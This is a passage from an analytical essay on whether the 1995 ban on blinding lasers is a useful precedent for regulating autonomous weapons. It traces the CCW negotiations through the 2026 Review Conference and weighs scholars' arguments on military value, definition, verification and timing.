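Human Rights Watch hoped that states would agree in December 2016 to negotiate a protocol and finish it within one or two years. The 2016 Review Conference set up a formal group of government experts, but only to explore options. In 2019 the CCW's members reaffirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but did not commit to any new rules.

The next Review Conference, in December 2021, ended with an agreement only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition in particular, and reported that campaigners were already considering a separate process outside the CCW.

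In 2023 the members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed work on a text without a decision on what it was for. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair drafted and revised these elements in what delegates called the "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened it considerably.

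In 2014 the Stop Killer Robots campaign wanted a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It now calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force", which could include regulation as well as prohibition. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

The ICRC still relies on the laser precedent. Its position paper, first issued in October 2025, counts Protocol IV and the St. Petersburg Declaration among the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament. It explains that full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons. It contrasts these weapons with landmines and nuclear weapons, which military powers are reluctant to renounce before their rivals do.

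If the laser ban succeeded because it came before deployment, as the ICRC suggests, the precedent has become harder to apply to autonomous weapons with each year of talks. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But the ICRC's paper opens by calling the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons "a fact of contemporary conflicts", and its definition covers missile defences, landmines and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target).

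### The Seventh Review Conference

In the autumn of 2026, states were considering two main proposals for a negotiating mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Both proposals were for a protocol, the same kind of legally binding instrument as the laser ban. Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim for a protocol.

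On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to begin negotiations. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstained, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Fewer countries support a binding treaty than voted for the resolution, which asked only for "an instrument" and did not say that it had to be binding. During the Review Conference, the campaign counted 98 supporters of binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Reuters put the number at around 100. The CCW has 128 parties.

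The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, but that by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. It adds that on Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anybody could explain. By that evening negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

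The majority kept making concessions through the night. It first replaced the protocol with an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

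The final mandate gives the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The resulting rules could be binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the deal was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's 2026 report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*.

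Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but his account of the last hours, which relies partly on what delegates told him, records only Russian objections. The United States had made its opposition clear earlier. A Swissinfo article excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* lists it among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Both governments had said before the conference that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Russia's objections at the end may therefore have spared the United States from using its own veto.

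### Why Vienna produced a protocol and Geneva did not

The laser ban took 22 years from Sweden's first proposal, longer than the 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons so far, but other governments paid no attention for most of that time. Once the CCW's preparatory experts took up lasers in August 1994, states adopted a protocol within 14 months. The same forum took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and its members have still not agreed to negotiate.

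About four times as many countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026 as had backed a laser protocol before the Vienna conference, yet they got much less, so lack of support does not explain the difference in outcome.

The opponents matter more. In January 1995, only the United States opposed having a laser protocol at all. In 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

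The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 1995 one opponent narrowed the text of the laser protocol, but once the United States had changed its position, no other state was determined to stop it. If the United States had changed its position in November 2026, Russia could still have blocked negotiations by itself. The consensus rule will apply again when the experts finish their work, so any state party can then prevent the instrument from being made binding. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997.

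No major opponent has reversed its position on autonomous weapons as the United States did on lasers. Russia and the United States resisted a treaty in 2021 and again in 2026, and American policy has moved further away from one. In his 2025 National Security Strategy, President Trump vows that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth set out a strategy to speed up the department's use of AI. In 1995, campaigners and members of Congress pressed Defense Secretary William Perry about a weapon that few of his officers would defend. Opponents of autonomous weapons now face a Pentagon that wants them, and they would also have to persuade Russia.

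## Objections to the comparison, and the replies

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof answered Human Rights Watch the same month it published *Precedent for Preemption*. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she agreed that autonomous weapons need new rules but argued that they share few of the features that made the laser ban succeed.

Crootof's argument draws on two historical studies. Her own *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) examines attempts to ban nine weapons and methods of warfare, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identifies eight traits that successful bans tend to share. Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) covers much of the same history and identifies six characteristics that affect whether states will regulate a weapon. Crootof combined the two lists into twelve conditions.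 The table applies them to blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, following her judgments where she gave them and adding what had changed by late 2026.

| A ban is more likely to succeed if | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| the weapon is ineffective | Partly met: useful, but not uniquely so | Not met: they can react faster than people and work where people could not survive |
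| other means can do the same job | Met: dazzlers and ordinary weapons | Often not met |
| the weapon is familiar and its effects are well understood | Met | Not met, though armies have more experience of them than in 2015 |
| rules already cover it or similar weapons | Weakly met: only general rules on injury | Not met, unless landmines count as autonomous weapons |
| it is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Met | Not met |
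| armed forces have not yet integrated it | Largely met: prototypes, and one model on sale | Not met in 2015, and further from being met now |
| it causes unnecessary suffering | Met, though the United States never conceded this | Not inherently: the injury depends on the munition |
| it is inherently indiscriminate | Not met: soldiers can aim a laser precisely | Disputed: some systems are far less predictable than others |
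| it alarms the public and campaigners | Met | Met |
| enough states are committed to a ban | Met once the United States changed its position | Not met: wide support, but major producers are opposed |
| the ban is clear and narrow | Met | Not met in 2015; narrower proposals now exist |
| others can identify violations | Partly met: injuries are visible, but a designer's intention is not | Not met |

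In 2015 Crootof thought that public concern was the only factor favouring a ban on autonomous weapons. Government support has grown greatly since May 2014, when only five states had called for a ban. Even so, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the Review Conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Crootof also warned that it matters which states support a treaty, because a ban can hardly succeed if the countries that make and use the weapon stay outside it.

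The twelve conditions are only a rough guide. Crootof does not weight them, and she derived them partly from the laser ban, so lasers would be expected to meet most of them. The condition about familiarity is also doubtful. Watts found that states accepted early limits on gas and biological weapons but resisted them for submarines, nuclear weapons and, at first, blinding lasers. He also cites research suggesting that soldiers distrust weapons with no familiar predecessor, in which case novelty could sometimes help a ban.

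### Military value

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter more than any other characteristic in determining whether states will restrict it. Wind and gravity do not deflect a laser beam, but other direct-fire weapons can reach every target that a blinding laser can. Crootof adds that a dazzler can often serve the same purpose. Armies therefore gave up little in 1995. States have been much less willing to limit submarines, aircraft and other inventions that gave them new ways to reach an enemy, and autonomous weapons are more like these.

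The value of autonomous weapons was less certain a decade ago. Watts (2016) judged in *Autonomous weapons* that states were unlikely to agree on specific rules soon, especially because they did not yet know how effective the weapons would be.

Human Rights Watch had anticipated the objection. It accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but concluded that this made a ban more urgent, because it feared an arms race, dangerous imbalances of power and far more widespread harm than lasers could cause. Crootof replied that the organization had not considered how these differences would affect states' willingness to give up autonomous weapons.

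It is true that urgency does not make states willing to ban a weapon, since the power that makes it dangerous also makes it attractive to own. Fear of an arms race can sometimes persuade governments. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gives the example of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which the naval powers signed largely to avoid a costly race to build warships. But the United States and Russia have given no sign that they would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons to having them.

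The ban on landmines is a better reply to the objection about military value. In 1997 states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, although armies around the world used them and the United States insisted that they were useful. By 2015 the treaty had 161 parties, and production and use had fallen sharply. Watts concludes that a patient campaign can get states to accept limits even on an effective and widely deployed weapon.

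However, China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, began to withdraw from it. States also adopted the ban outside the CCW and only after mines had injured civilians for decades. The mine ban shows that many governments will renounce a useful weapon, but it does not support the claim, for which campaigners cite the laser ban, that they will do so in advance.

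Supporters of regulation also cite landmines. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* draws on the CCW's 1996 protocol, which restricted mines without banning all of them, and argues that regulation would probably work better than a ban. The ICRC treats the restrictions on mines as a step toward the full prohibition. The two readings are compatible, because states could start by restricting autonomous weapons and strengthen the restrictions later.

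### Definition

Protocol IV bans one kind of device, whereas Human Rights Watch acknowledges that "fully autonomous weapon" describes a broad class. Crootof thinks the choice of definition may decide whether a ban succeeds. States may accept a definition that covers only very advanced machines, but they will remain free to use most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. If the definition also covers simpler machines, states will refuse to give up technology they consider necessary. Crootof also cites Nicolas Marsh's point that a machine that could reason as well as a human might be able to make the ethical judgments that campaigners say robots cannot make.

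France has favoured a narrow definition of the weapons to be banned. In 2021 Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that France and others would prohibit only systems that operate without any human interaction, or systems that other autonomous machines might build. Such a ban would be easy to accept because it would affect few, if any, weapons that armies want.

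The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, and concluded that it had followed them too closely. They propose that states require human control over the use of force, so that a treaty would not have to define a category of banned machines. They would also base the case for a treaty mainly on human dignity. On this view, letting a machine select a person to kill treats that person as an object, which is wrong even if the machine never mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

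The argument from dignity has the advantage of not depending on the limits of current technology, but it will not convince everyone. Crootof notes that a bullet from a robot sentry causes the same injury as one from a human sentry, and a gunner who shells a distant trench does not consider each victim as an individual either.

A requirement of human control would also need its own definition, since a person who approves each target has more control than one who watches a screen and can cancel an attack. The requirement would be closer in form to Protocol IV's duty to take precautions with every laser than to its ban on blinding laser weapons. Like that duty, it would regulate how weapons are used, and such rules have a poor record, while complete bans have generally lasted better. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states once tried to allow submarines and bombers to attack some targets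 but not others, and that these limits collapsed in wartime.

### Verification

Crootof doubts that other countries could tell when a state had broken a ban. Only the army that deploys an autonomous weapon knows whether a human is supervising it. Reports conflicted, for example, on how much the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot, could do without its operators.

But Protocol IV has no inspections either. Scharre and Lamberth list several agreements without formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas. They think states need only some way to see whether their rivals comply. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, perhaps because its parties assumed they could see one another building large warships.

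This answers the demand for inspections, but autonomous weapons are still harder to monitor than lasers. A doctor can examine an injured eye for signs of a laser burn, even if nobody can prove what the laser's makers intended. A missile does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target. An army could also change a weapon's software to remove the human decision without changing how the weapon looks.

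Cheating would also matter more with autonomous weapons than with blinding lasers. An army that secretly kept blinding lasers would probably have gained little, so its rivals could accept some uncertainty about whether it had complied. They would find it much harder to accept the same uncertainty about a weapon that might decide a battle.

### Timing

Critics have said both that it is too early for a ban and that it is too late. In *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), Jensen (2015) argues that states usually need to see a weapon in use before they can regulate it well, and he treats the laser ban as a rare exception.

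One of Jensen's examples is the attempt at The Hague in 1899 to ban attacks from balloons. Delegates rejected a permanent ban because they did not know how the technology would develop, and agreed to a five-year moratorium instead. They renewed it in 1907, but Germany, Russia and France did not sign, and the moratorium failed to prevent air attacks in the First World War. Jensen takes this as a reason to wait. It could also be a reason to act early, since aircraft became harder to restrict once armies had learned how useful they were.

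Crootof thought in 2015 that it was already too late for a preemptive ban. Israel, Russia and South Korea reportedly had autonomous weapons guarding borders and bases, and Israel and Britain had missiles that selected their own targets after launch. Events since then have strengthened her argument and weakened Jensen's. According to the ICRC, it is "no longer a question of whether" armies will use autonomous weapons.

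States could still ban particular uses before they become common. In a 2026 joint appeal, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines autonomously targeting humans. Their wording implies that this is not yet normal practice. It is not entirely new, though, because the ICRC counts anti-personnel mines, which a person's footstep sets off, as autonomous weapons.

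### A ban on targeting people

Several groups have proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people while leaving others legal. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, supported such a ban but argued that it would not be enough on its own. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that ten governments, including Argentina and the Philippines, wanted a CCW protocol that would also prohibit fully autonomous and insufficiently predictable systems. Guterres and Spoljaric now ask for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on anti-personnel ones, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Review Conference, urged states to revisit a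 specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be much closer to Protocol IV than a ban on all autonomous weapons. It would still allow the missile-defense systems that armies already rely on, just as the protocol left anti-equipment lasers legal. It would also come closer to meeting Crootof's condition that a ban be clear and narrow.

A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would also have some of Protocol IV's problems. Attacking a vehicle can harm its driver, just as aiming a laser at binoculars can blind their user, so negotiators would have to decide whether a drone that attacks trucks autonomously is targeting people. If they copied the words "specifically designed" from Protocol IV, a government could describe a weapon as anti-vehicle even if it could also attack infantry. Crootof warns that exemptions of this kind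 attract more states to a treaty but undermine other aims of the campaign for a ban, such as limiting military investment in autonomy.

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would also require armies to give up more than Protocol IV did. Few senior American officers in 1995 thought it useful to blind enemy soldiers, but attacking enemy soldiers is a basic task of every army.

### Dunlap's objection to the laser ban

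Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general and military lawyer, objects to the laser ban itself. He argues that it makes little moral sense to forbid soldiers to blind enemies they may lawfully kill. He also points out that the ban rests on medical facts that may change, because doctors may one day restore sight that a laser has destroyed.

Some writers who regard the ban as a success also find it strange to prohibit blinding soldiers but allow killing them. Crootof calls the distinction "morally bizarre", though explainable, and Scharre and Lamberth say it is not obvious why blinding is worse than killing. The best defence is still Peters's point that the realistic alternative to blinding is often a wound that heals. A ban also doesn't have to be morally consistent to work. Scharre and Lamberth note, for example, that governments may use riot control agents, such as tear gas, against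 rioting civilians but not against enemy soldiers.

The protocol already allows for medical progress. Its definition of blindness covers only uncorrectable injuries, so a laser would fall outside the ban if surgeons learned to repair all the damage it caused. Lawyers would still have to decide whether an injury counts as correctable if only hospitals in rich countries can treat it.

Dunlap's point about changing facts is a more serious problem for a ban on autonomous weapons. If states justified the ban by saying that machines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, better machines could undermine that justification. Rosert and Sauer's argument from dignity avoids this risk.

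### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth explain the mixed record of arms control with two factors, desirability (whether states want a limit) and feasibility (whether they can make it work). Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can comply with it in war, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to cooperate.

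Blinding lasers were a good candidate for a ban for two reasons. People saw the injury as especially cruel, and armies could still use dazzlers to disable an enemy temporarily. The rule was also simple, and it defined the banned weapons by their intended purpose. Scharre and Lamberth think defining weapons this way helps a preemptive ban last, because negotiators rarely predict the technical details of a new weapon correctly.

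Artificial intelligence is much harder to control than blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and say that a general ban on its military use would be like promising in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry. But states did restrict particular products of the industrial age, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, and they might also agree to limit particular military uses of artificial intelligence. Scharre and Lamberth name autonomous weapons as one of the areas scholars are studying.

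By these criteria, autonomous weapons as a class are a poor candidate for a ban. They have high military value, the category is poorly defined, and many states would have to cooperate. A ban covering only autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer, and its supporters would have a stronger moral argument. But those weapons would still have military value, compliance would still be hard to verify, and many states would still have to cooperate.

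Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states keep to it. The United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from pursuing neutron bombs without any formal agreement, while states broke binding rules on gas in the First World War. Fear of retaliation in kind often restrained states more than an agreement's legal status did. A non-binding text on autonomous weapons could therefore have some effect, but even a binding treaty would be fragile if armies could not tell whether their enemies were complying.
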